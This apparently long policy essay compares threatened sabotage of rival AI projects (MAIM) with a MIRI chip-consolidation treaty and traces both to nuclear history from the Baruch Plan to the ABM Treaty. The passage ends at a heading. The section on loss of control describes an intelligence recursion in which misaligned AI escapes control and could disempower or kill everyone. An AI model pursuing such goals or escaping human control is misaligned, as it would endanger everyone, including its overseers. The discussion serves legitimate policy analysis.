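# Threatened sabotage or a chip treaty: two ways to stop a race to superintelligence

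## The two proposals in outline

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several of the world's richest companies are trying. A government that expects a rival country to build it first has a reason to hurry, which gives the rival a reason to hurry too.

Two proposals from 2025 are meant to stop that race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argued that states can use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted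 a treaty under which states would gather AI chips into monitored facilities and ban large training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

Both proposals depend on the fact that building the most capable AI takes a very large number of specialised chips, housed in buildings that satellites can photograph and missiles can hit.

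### Chips, datacenters and training runs

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. In a training run, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Most of the learning has traditionally come from a first stage called pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

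AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations side by side. Analysts compare them using one model, NVIDIA's H100, as the yardstick: an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, or about 990 trillion operations a second at the numerical precision that the treaty draft uses for counting. One such operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers, is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that go into it:

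total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Running at half their peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs, 100,000 H100s would take nearly four months to complete a run of that size. Sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly 2,000 years.

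The largest training runs have probably grown since Grok 4. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a rough figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, though this is an outsider's inference. The longer trend is better established. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard shows that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

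During a run the chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them close together in giant datacenters and join them with very fast links. The largest known datacenter by computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and by the arithmetic above it could repeat the Grok 4 run in about eight days. The largest by electrical power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, is a site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. A site this large takes around two years to build, and Epoch AI's researchers, who have no access to secret intelligence, follow the construction through satellite images and building permits.

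Ownership is also concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. China is well behind in the size of individual sites, at least those known to outsiders. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's datacenter at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

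The world's AI chips are spread across many sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the 13 large American datacenters in its public database at launch accounted for only about 15% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Large datacenters both train models and run them for users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing in 2025 was divided about evenly between research and development, which includes training, and serving its roughly one billion users. Disabling a datacenter to stop a training run may well cut off many ordinary customers too.

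AI progress also depends on more than chips. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computation spent on a model and its scores on standard tests, and they conclude that controlling chips gives substantial control over AI. But better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year, on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, so after three years a developer could match an old result with about a twenty-seventh of the computation. Recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the first stage and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Developers have also learned to spread some training across several sites, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes has made many projects less dependent on large central facilities. For now, though, the most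 ambitious projects still need enormous numbers of chips.

### Domination and loss of control

Two separate fears could lead a state to resort to sabotage, or to accept inspectors in its own datacenters, to keep another state from building superintelligence.

One danger is domination by a rival whose project works and who stays in charge of the superintelligence it has built. Superintelligence would speed up every kind of military research. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of resulting advantage. At the lower level, a state might get a cyberweapon that could wreck another country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear weapons usable. At the higher level, which they call a strategic monopoly, even nuclear weapons would no longer protect their owners, perhaps because the leading state could locate every missile submarine or shoot down whatever is launched, and all other states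 would have to accept its terms.

The other fear is that the rival loses control of its AI. The usual worry is an intelligence recursion, in which AIs carry out all AI research and design their own successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine running 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, ten years of progress would fit into one, and the people nominally in charge might not be able to follow what was happening. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the likely result of a recursion at full speed. Scher and colleagues trace the risk to how models are made. An AI's behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions, so engineers cannot simply give it a chosen goal or confidently predict how it will act in a situation unlike its training. A system with the wrong goals and enough ability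 could disempower or kill everyone, including the people who built it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

A state that fears domination can get some relief by catching up, since two comparable AI systems may balance each other. Catching up does not reduce the risk of losing control of an AI, and probably increases it, because a second project could also have an accident. The leading state has no reason to fear its own victory, so a rival would have to give it a reason to stop. But an AI that escapes control would endanger the leader too, which should be reason enough to stop if the leader believes it could happen. Even then, the leader might take the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials could accept a 10% or greater chance of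 losing control if the alternative looked like defeat.

The sabotage proposal responds to both the fear of losing control of a superintelligence and the fear of a shift in the balance of power. The MIRI treaty responds mainly to the fear of losing control, although Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also appeal to governments worried mainly about the balance of power.

### What each proposal would do

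Hendrycks and colleagues call their arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state acts for itself, and no law forbids any AI project. A project becomes a target when a rival judges it to be a bid for one-sided dominance or to carry an unacceptable risk of losing control. States find such projects mostly by spying, though they might later agree to inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless datacenter by mistake. They respond with a maiming attack, meaning any act intended to disable a rival's AI project. Hackers might first secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, the state might move to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally to missiles. Since every government can foresee this, the argument goes, none has much to gain from starting such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a description of how the great powers already deal with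 each other and partly as something those powers should work to maintain.

Under the MIRI treaty, the United States and China lead a coalition that they try to extend to nearly every country. Its members ban training runs above a fixed number of FLOP (10^24 in the draft, a five-hundredth of the Grok 4 figure) and ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. They put all but small groups of chips into a limited number of declared facilities (chip consolidation), where inspectors check what the chips are doing. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers look for hidden chips and secret projects. Violators face diplomatic pressure and sanctions first and, as a last resort, cyberattacks, seizure of their chips or military strikes. The halt continues until the coalition is satisfied that superintelligence can be built safely, which Scher and colleagues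 think could take decades.

Under either proposal, states could end up destroying a datacenter. The treaty sets a written limit and many steps that come before force, while under MAIM any capable state may decide for itself that a rival has gone too far.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means persuading someone not to do something by changing what they expect to happen if they try. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gain, while deterrence by denial makes the attempt likely to fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, uses the example of a parked car. Installing theft-prevention devices or leaving nothing valuable inside is denial, because it makes the car a poor target. The prospect of prison is punishment, which doesn't physically protect the car but will deter a thief who takes the threat seriously.

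In war, punishment has often meant threatening "to destroy large portions of an opponent's civilian population and industry", in the words of the political scientist John Mearsheimer (quoted by the Atlantic Council, 2021). Border defence shows how denial differs from punishment. A country can station enough troops where an invasion is likely that the invader would probably lose the battle there. Or its ally can post a small "tripwire" force, too weak to stop an invasion, whose destruction would bring the ally's full strength into the war. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) counts the strong garrison as denial but not the tripwire, whose job is to set off retaliation. In practice the categories overlap, as *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* acknowledges, because a garrison that can win the battle will also kill many invaders, and the expected losses deter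 too.

A maiming attack that ruins a training run is mostly denial, because although the racing state also loses time and money, the main effect is that it doesn't get superintelligence. Threatening something else the state values, such as its wider power grid, is punishment, and Hendrycks and colleagues keep such threats in reserve. The treaty also combines denial and punishment. Its sanctions punish, and chip consolidation helps with denial because other states can disable chips more easily when they know the chips' locations.

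A threat of denial depends on the sabotage physically working, so a government that believes its project would survive has little reason to hold back. A threat of punishment can target something other than the project, but the other side must believe that the threatener would strike despite the risk of retaliation.

### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A pre-emptive attack is meant to stop an attack that a state believes is imminent, for example by destroying enemy bombers that are fuelled, armed and waiting on the runway. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability it does not yet have, for example by bombing a factory that would start producing bombers in three years. Governments find a preventive attack much harder to defend as self-defence, in large part because it relies on a forecast rather than on evidence of what the enemy is doing now.

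Sabotaging an unfinished training run is preventive on these definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "preventive sabotage" in their summary, though elsewhere they also write of pre-emptive attacks. Scher and colleagues prefer "pre-emptive actions" and justify them by the right of self-defence, arguing that threats from superintelligence would be too large and too fast to wait for. Most of the actions they would authorise are preventive in the ordinary sense, but they have a point about speed. If an intelligence recursion took a system from harmless to overwhelming within weeks, there might be no time to act between the stage when an attack is still preventive and the stage when it is too late.

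Governments faced earlier versions of these choices with nuclear weapons, and both proposals borrow from what governments did then. How far that experience counts as evidence depends on which nuclear strategy each proposal descends from, and on whether AI chips resemble uranium or missiles in the ways that mattered. It is also uncertain whether the threat of sabotage would stop a determined government, and whether inspectors could find enough hidden chips for rivals to trust a ban. The treaty's last resort closely resembles the sabotage threatened in the other proposal, so states might not have to choose between the two.

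## 1945 to 1949: the plan to put atomic energy under international control

When the Second World War ended, only the United States had atomic bombs. According to Atomic Archive's online history *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the wartime bomb project, thought the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. Once it ended, they believed, only an international agreement against secret research and surprise attack could give anyone security. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada publicly called for such an agreement. The Soviet Union joined the call in December, and in January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out the terms.

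Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the American preparations and took advice from a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the board. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was its physicist, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The board studied the problem for about seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed what became known as international control, under which an international body, rather than states, would own or run every activity that could lead to a bomb.

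### Why inspection was not enough

Most early proposals would have outlawed the bomb, let each country develop atomic energy for itself, and sent inspectors to check for cheating. The board started from this idea and unanimously rejected it. Peaceful and military work share most of their steps. A reactor that generates electricity from uranium also makes plutonium, which can be used in another reactor or in a bomb. An inspector at a lawful plant would therefore have to judge what its owner meant to do with the plutonium.

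Inspection would also have been an enormous job. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, from the rest. The inspectors would have to check instruments and accounts, question people of every rank, and keep track of where scientists worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would want the job, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined America's Prohibition squads. They also expected an agency that only policed to fall behind technically, which would leave its inspectors unable to search intelligently for kinds of factory they had never heard of.

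Barnard and colleagues' deepest objection was that the ban might provoke the violations it was supposed to prevent. If every country could lawfully run plants that were a short step from bomb production, suspicion would be constant, and a government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to start secret work of its own. They still considered inspection vital, but they wanted to change the rules so that there would be much less to inspect.

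### Dangerous activities and the Atomic Development Authority

International control was possible because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a slightly more abundant metal, can also yield bomb material, but only with a good deal of uranium to start the process. Barnard and colleagues noted that rich deposits of both form only under special geological conditions, which limits the area a control agency has to watch. This was a little optimistic, because poorer ores are widespread, as Wu (1972) points out in *The Baruch Plan*, a history written for the US Congress.

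Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved, or with minor changes could solve, any of the main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and building the weapon. In 1946 the list consisted of

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium-235
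- running reactors that make plutonium and plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives.

Countries and companies could do the rest, mostly under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually operate power stations on "denatured" fuel, which contained additives that made it unsuitable for bombs. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one such station would need two or three years to make a few weapons. They admitted that new techniques might make denatured fuel more dangerous, and wanted regular reviews of the line between safe and dangerous work.

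A new United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would take over all the dangerous activities. Since only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else's mine would break the rules as soon as it opened, and inspectors would not have to prove what the owner planned to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues called such a violation a "red light". An operation that is banned outright is also much easier to identify than a hidden abuse inside a lawful one.

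Running the plants would also keep the authority well informed. Scientists would want to work for an organisation that built reactors, and its engineers would learn a lot about a country's atomic activities by working there. The authority would study explosives so that it could recognise new routes to a bomb. If it suspected secret work somewhere it had no right to enter, it might ask the International Court to request access. Barnard and colleagues accepted that some risk of secret work would remain, but they thought the whole chain from mine to bomb, on a scale large enough to threaten anyone, was too big to hide.

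### Safety through warning time

Barnard and colleagues wrote that the authority could not defend its own plants. A United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against the army of the surrounding country, so their plan relied on time instead.

The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that no state had a decisive share on its own soil. It would keep stocks of bomb-grade material small and choose plant designs that were hard to convert to weapons production. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the whole world would know before that government had a usable arsenal. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that the government would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. In that time, other governments could take over the plants on their own territory and make bombs too, or attack.

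The time between breaking a limit and reaching the forbidden capability is now called breakout time. The 1946 plan would work only if

time to detect the violation + time to respond < breakout time

An open seizure would be detected almost immediately. A secret programme might go unnoticed for longer, which is why Barnard and colleagues wanted the international authority to take control of uranium before doing anything else. A violator with no legal source of ore would have to start by mining it illegally, and would risk discovery at that first step.

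Only other states could stop a violator. Wu quotes a scenario that one member of the board imagined while drafting the report. The ruler of a fictional Ruritania breaks the agreement by sending soldiers to push the authority's staff out of a factory. The other countries in the agreement get no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors and go to war with conventional weapons, and the atomic plant is "the first target for the attacking planes". According to Wu, the board expected a violation would probably lead to war, but left enforcement out of the report because it considered the matter political. Acheson and Conant described the plan mainly as a way to warn other countries, so that they could take preventive or punitive action.

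So international control already depended on states' own military power. In the Ruritanian case, that meant preventively bombing an unfinished weapons project. Spreading the plants across countries would also deter seizures, since a government that seized its plants could expect rivals to seize theirs and would gain no head start. The plan's weakness was that governments might not act. A year would be long enough to bomb a factory, but a coalition could easily spend that year arguing, especially if the violator were a great power with a large army.

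### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch addressed the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the proposed international authority, its monopoly on dangerous work and the spreading of plants around the world. He was slightly more flexible about ownership, asking for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and his main addition was punishment for violations.

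Baruch wanted the treaty to set swift and certain penalties for having or using a bomb, having or separating bomb material, seizing the authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such a penalty. Baruch asked them to give up their veto in atomic matters.

Wu reports that the Acheson and Lilienthal groups had unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought them unworkable. Lilienthal granted that their plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch thought the warning would be too short to allow for debate. He told the commission that a state might produce a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. His estimate was closer to the board's than it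 sounds, because he was counting the months to a first bomb, while the board was counting the months to a militarily useful number. Baruch conceded that presumably no nation would start a war with just one bomb.

Baruch was in effect adding deterrence by punishment to a plan that had relied on warning. Abolishing the veto would probably not have achieved much, since punishing a great power could mean war whatever the voting rules, and governments would still have had to decide whether to fight. An American proposal to broaden the right of self-defence might have mattered more. Article 51 of the Charter recognises that right against armed attack, and an American memorandum suggested that the treaty could define "armed attack" to include certain preparations for an atomic strike. States could then have attacked a violator early and claimed self-defence, without waiting for the Security Council.

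The board had left open when the United States would disarm. Baruch promised that the country would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock after the control system was operating effectively, with punishments in place.

### The Soviet counterproposal and the end of the talks

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. His three-page draft, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons. It would also have required states to destroy existing ones within three months, at a time when only the United States had any. Each country would pass laws to punish violators, and international supervision would follow once a committee had worked out its form.

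In July Gromyko rejected the American plan as a whole and in its parts. He said the proposed inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty and that no inspection could guarantee peace. But he accepted international penalties in principle. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported him as saying the Security Council should act against violators and, if necessary, impose sanctions. The Soviet Union would, however, have kept its veto in the Council.

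The Soviet Union's stated position softened in the autumn, as cables from Stalin's files show. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned in October that his country appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. The Soviet Union still rejected international ownership. By 1947 it was offering periodic inspections of declared plants, but the commission's majority complained that the Soviet proposals almost ignored hidden plants.

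The commission's scientists had found no technical reason to think effective control was impossible. The findings proposed for the commission's first report included a ban on atomic weapons and a statement that a ban alone would not be enough, according to a telegram from Gromyko published by the Wilson Center (1946). At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members approved the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. It then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

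By early 1947, the plan had no real chance of being adopted, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, but talks continued for almost three years. The commission drafted detailed rules on search warrants and where to place stockpiles, rejected 12 Soviet amendments, and reported a stalemate in May 1948. The United States proposed suspending the commission's work, and the Ukrainian delegate objected at the UN Security Council. The General Assembly pressed for more talks, which stopped in November 1949, two months after the United States announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The two countries were on the way to mutual assured destruction, in which each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

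### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and no treaty would have stopped him. He had begun a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Four decades later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The Wilson Center similarly interprets the cables of late 1946 as showing that Stalin wanted to stop the United States from profiting politically from its monopoly, and that a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him do so. The evidence about his intentions is strong, though Gromyko's statement came long after the event and nobody tested Stalin with a more attractive offer.

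The American terms gave him little reason to reconsider. Barnard and colleagues had assured American readers that their country would be ahead in atomic weapons if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition. American officials had grounds for caution, because the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while large Soviet armies remained in Europe. But the Soviet Union would have had to let an international agency own mines and plants on its territory and send surveyors across it. Gromyko called the ownership scheme "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

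Wu criticises the American side for relying too heavily on a technical design and paying too little attention to Soviet requirements. The dispute over the veto made agreement even harder, because it drew the talks into an argument about the basic bargain behind the United Nations and gave the Soviet Union a reason to oppose the plan that had little to do with atomic energy. But dropping the veto clause would not have settled the disagreements about ownership, inspection or timing.

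Timing was especially difficult because each side wanted the other to go first. The American plan began with surveying and controlling uranium worldwide, so the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while the United States still had its bombs. The Americans set no date for getting rid of them, and the commission, in which the Soviet Union was heavily outvoted, would have decided when each stage was complete. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs, its main counterweight to the Soviet army, in the hope that a second agreement, on controls, would follow. The Soviet Union itself recognised that nothing guaranteed the second agreement.

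Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Barnard and colleagues had also understood the Soviet side. As long as all the big plants were in the United States, they wrote, other countries would have to rely for their security on America's peaceful intentions or on secret atomic programmes of their own. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the negotiations Wu draws on, thought the timing of American disarmament was perhaps the most fundamental disagreement.

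Stalin's determination was probably enough to defeat the plan. But the problem of who goes first would have troubled even a more willing Soviet government, because one side would have had to trust the other for months or years. This problem was so severe in 1946 because one country already had the weapon. A ban on something nobody has built yet, such as superintelligence, avoids the worst of it, although the country with the most advanced technology still has more to give up.

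### Features of international control

The 1946 plan had six features that can be used to judge how closely a later proposal, such as the AI treaty drafts of the 2020s, is related to it:

1. It controls a scarce physical input, as the 1946 plan controlled uranium, because every practical route to the weapon requires it.
2. It bans certain activities by states whatever their purpose, so that inspectors only have to find the activity.
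3. An international body owns or runs those activities. A treaty that leaves them in national hands and relies on inspectors is closer to the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues rejected.
4. It limits the size, location and design of facilities so that other states have time to respond to a violation.
5. It relies on member states, and not on an international army, to stop a serious violator.
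6. It takes effect in stages, with rules about what each country must give up and when.

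## 1949 to 2026: deterrence by retaliation, and attacks on nuclear programmes

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, two hostile countries had the weapon and no agreement limited what either could do with it. Governments have responded to this kind of danger in two ways, which people often confuse because both rely on the threat of force. One is deterrence by retaliation, in which a government accepts that its rival has nuclear weapons and threatens to answer their use in kind. The other is preventive attack, which aims to stop the rival from getting the weapons at all. Cold War mutual assured destruction (MAD) grew out of deterrence by retaliation, while the efforts to keep China, Iraq and Iran from building a bomb belong to the history of preventive attack.

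### Why weapons have to survive an attack

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, worked out the basic idea of deterrence by retaliation while only the United States had atomic bombs. Robert Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. A country that expected to lose its own cities a few hours or days later would gain little by striking first, and even the winner would suffer far more destruction than Germany had in losing the Second World War. Brodie wrote that the American military's main purpose had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

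Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack, or merely the attacker's belief that there was a good chance. The victim did have to know whom to hit, which he considered obvious in a world with only two or three great powers. He also saw a danger in international control, because a country that secretly evaded a ban on bombs would have a monopoly that nobody else knew about, and nobody could retaliate. So he wanted any such system to have safeguards that were practically 100% effective.

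In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, argued that weapons do not deter an attack that would destroy them on the ground. He argued that a country needs "a capability to strike second", meaning that it can still hit back after the enemy's strongest attack. He thought it was a serious mistake to believe, as many people did by the late 1950s, that two nuclear arsenals automatically cancelled each other out.

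The journalist Richard Rovere had suggested that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers could deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even if each bomber stood at a separate base in an extremely strong shelter, its chance of surviving would be about one in a million. Survival was only one of six hurdles he listed. The force has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite the enemy's shelters and evacuation. The enemy can study the whole sequence and choose when and how to attack to exploit its weakest point.

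This way of thinking changed how planners compared weapons. In 1966 the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, compared the ten-year cost of different missiles per thousand pounds of payload in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. He put the cost at $4.5 million for a Minuteman II missile in an underground silo and $14.2 million for a submarine-launched Polaris A-3. But when he counted only payload that would survive a heavy Soviet attack and work, Polaris was cheaper, at $31.8 million compared with $62 million for Minuteman.

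### How many weapons are enough

McNamara (1967), in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, defined his standard, assured destruction, as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. A first-strike capability is the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces, not just to fire first. Soviet planners also worried about a first strike. McNamara had noted in 1966 that they were putting new missiles into hardened, scattered silos, apparently to protect them from an American attack. When both sides can retaliate, neither has a first-strike capability, and the result is mutual assured destruction.

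American officials defined unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union as killing 20 to 25% of its population and destroying half of its industry, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, which summarises a book by two of McNamara's analysts. The analysts' office calculated that 100 delivered warheads of one megaton each would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the population, and destroy 59% of industry. Two hundred would kill 21% and destroy 72%, just meeting the standard.

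In 1967 the United States kept more than 2,200 nuclear weapons on alert, averaging over a megaton each. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of the weapons that survive a Soviet attack work properly, and that each Soviet interceptor missile shoots down one of them. Then

warheads delivered = (surviving warheads × 0.8) − interceptors

and the number that must survive, if 200 are to arrive, depends heavily on the defences:

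| Soviet interceptors | American warheads that must survive | Share of the 2,200 on alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 11% |
| 100 | 375 | 17% |
| 200 | 500 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 68% |
| 1,560 | 2,200 | 100% |

Without defences, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy almost nine-tenths of the US alert force in a first strike, including submarines hidden at sea. McNamara could therefore be confident that the Soviet Union had no first-strike capability and would not get one soon.

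Officials knew that the threshold was a judgement rather than a scientific finding. According to a government critique of the missile programme, published by the Office of the Historian, the case for buying 1,200 Minuteman missiles would, with small changes of emphasis, also justify 950. On the expected assumptions, buying 1,200 rather than 950 would raise Soviet deaths in an American second strike from 68% of the population to 71%. Without any Minutemen, other American weapons would kill 47%, but only 17% if many things went wrong. Planning for that pessimistic case largely determined the size of the arsenal.

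### Arms control between enemies

The lower rows of the table show why defensive weapons worried McNamara. If the Soviet Union had more than 1,560 interceptors, American retaliation would fall short of the standard even if a Soviet first strike destroyed nothing. In 1966 he had considered a possible Soviet system of more than 4,000 interceptors by 1972, at a cost of about $25 billion over five years. He planned to respond to such a system with missiles that carried several warheads each and with devices to confuse the defences. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) describes the general pattern, in which one side's defences lead the other to build more offensive weapons. Defences also make striking first more tempting in a crisis, because a defence that could never stop a full attack might stop the few weapons left after a first strike.

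McNamara explained the problem to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in June 1967. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021).

American strategists had been developing a theory of such cooperation for several years. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin treated arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies. Two hostile governments can share an interest in avoiding war, limiting it if it comes, and spending less on preparing for it. Disarmament is only one way to serve these interests. An agreement that makes a first strike less attractive can be useful even if both sides keep large arsenals or add new weapons that are harder to destroy.

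The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty, 1972) followed this logic. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against missiles, leaving most of their own people exposed so that the other side could still retaliate. Each could defend one area around its capital and another around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area per country. The treaty also banned mobile systems and any based at sea, in the air or in space. In the worked example, a single permitted site raises the number of American warheads that must survive from 250 to 375, still only about a sixth of the alert force.

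Article XII of the treaty let each side verify the other's compliance by "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other monitoring equipment that a country operates itself. Neither side could interfere with the other's equipment or use deliberate concealment to defeat it. A joint Standing Consultative Commission dealt with ambiguous activities and accidental interference. The treaty did not require foreign inspectors, let alone the international ownership that the Baruch Plan had demanded. It could work without them because launch sites and large radars are hard to hide from satellites, and because a side would have needed hundreds of secret interceptors to make a significant difference.

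The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. The treaty had lasted almost 30 years, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says it made further cuts in the two arsenals possible.

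However, neither government fully believed in mutual vulnerability. Documents from the National Security Archive show that both kept looking for a strategic advantage. In 1966 McNamara himself wanted to deny the Soviet Union any cheap way to have both a secure retaliatory force and good defences. The two governments remained vulnerable mainly because neither could find a way to end their vulnerability that it could afford. The treaty made this existing situation safer and more predictable.

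### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

During the four years of American monopoly, some people hoped to prevent this standoff. The best known was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. Hendrycks and colleagues cite him as having proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but his public position was more conditional. Between 1945 and early 1948 he argued that the West should form an alliance, demand that the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, and threaten war if it refused. In a speech published in January 1948 he called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. If it did not, he thought a war in the next year or two might be short, because only one side would have atomic bombs.

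Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes this from a call for immediate war, which Russell had rejected in a letter of September 1945. Perkins also argues that it mattered morally that Russell expected the threat to work. That expectation faded after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet opposition to the Baruch Plan. Russell still endorsed the threat, but in March 1948 he offered no opinion on whether the Soviet Union would comply, and that May he wrote in a private letter, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

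Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, also defends Russell, who aimed to prevent a war by threatening one. The philosopher Douglas Lackey thought it made almost no difference that the threat was conditional, because the ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm itself and make war, and could have remained socialist. The record supports Perkins and Blitz about Russell's public statements. But the threat would have depended on a willingness to carry it out, as Russell admitted in a 1959 interview: "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

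The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 ended any prospect of a short, one-sided war. In 1959 Brodie attacked the idea of preventive war in a passage reproduced by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). He found it bizarre to choose such a terrible war now, mostly on the assumption that later leaders would be too stupid to handle the problem.

### American planning against China, 1960 to 1964

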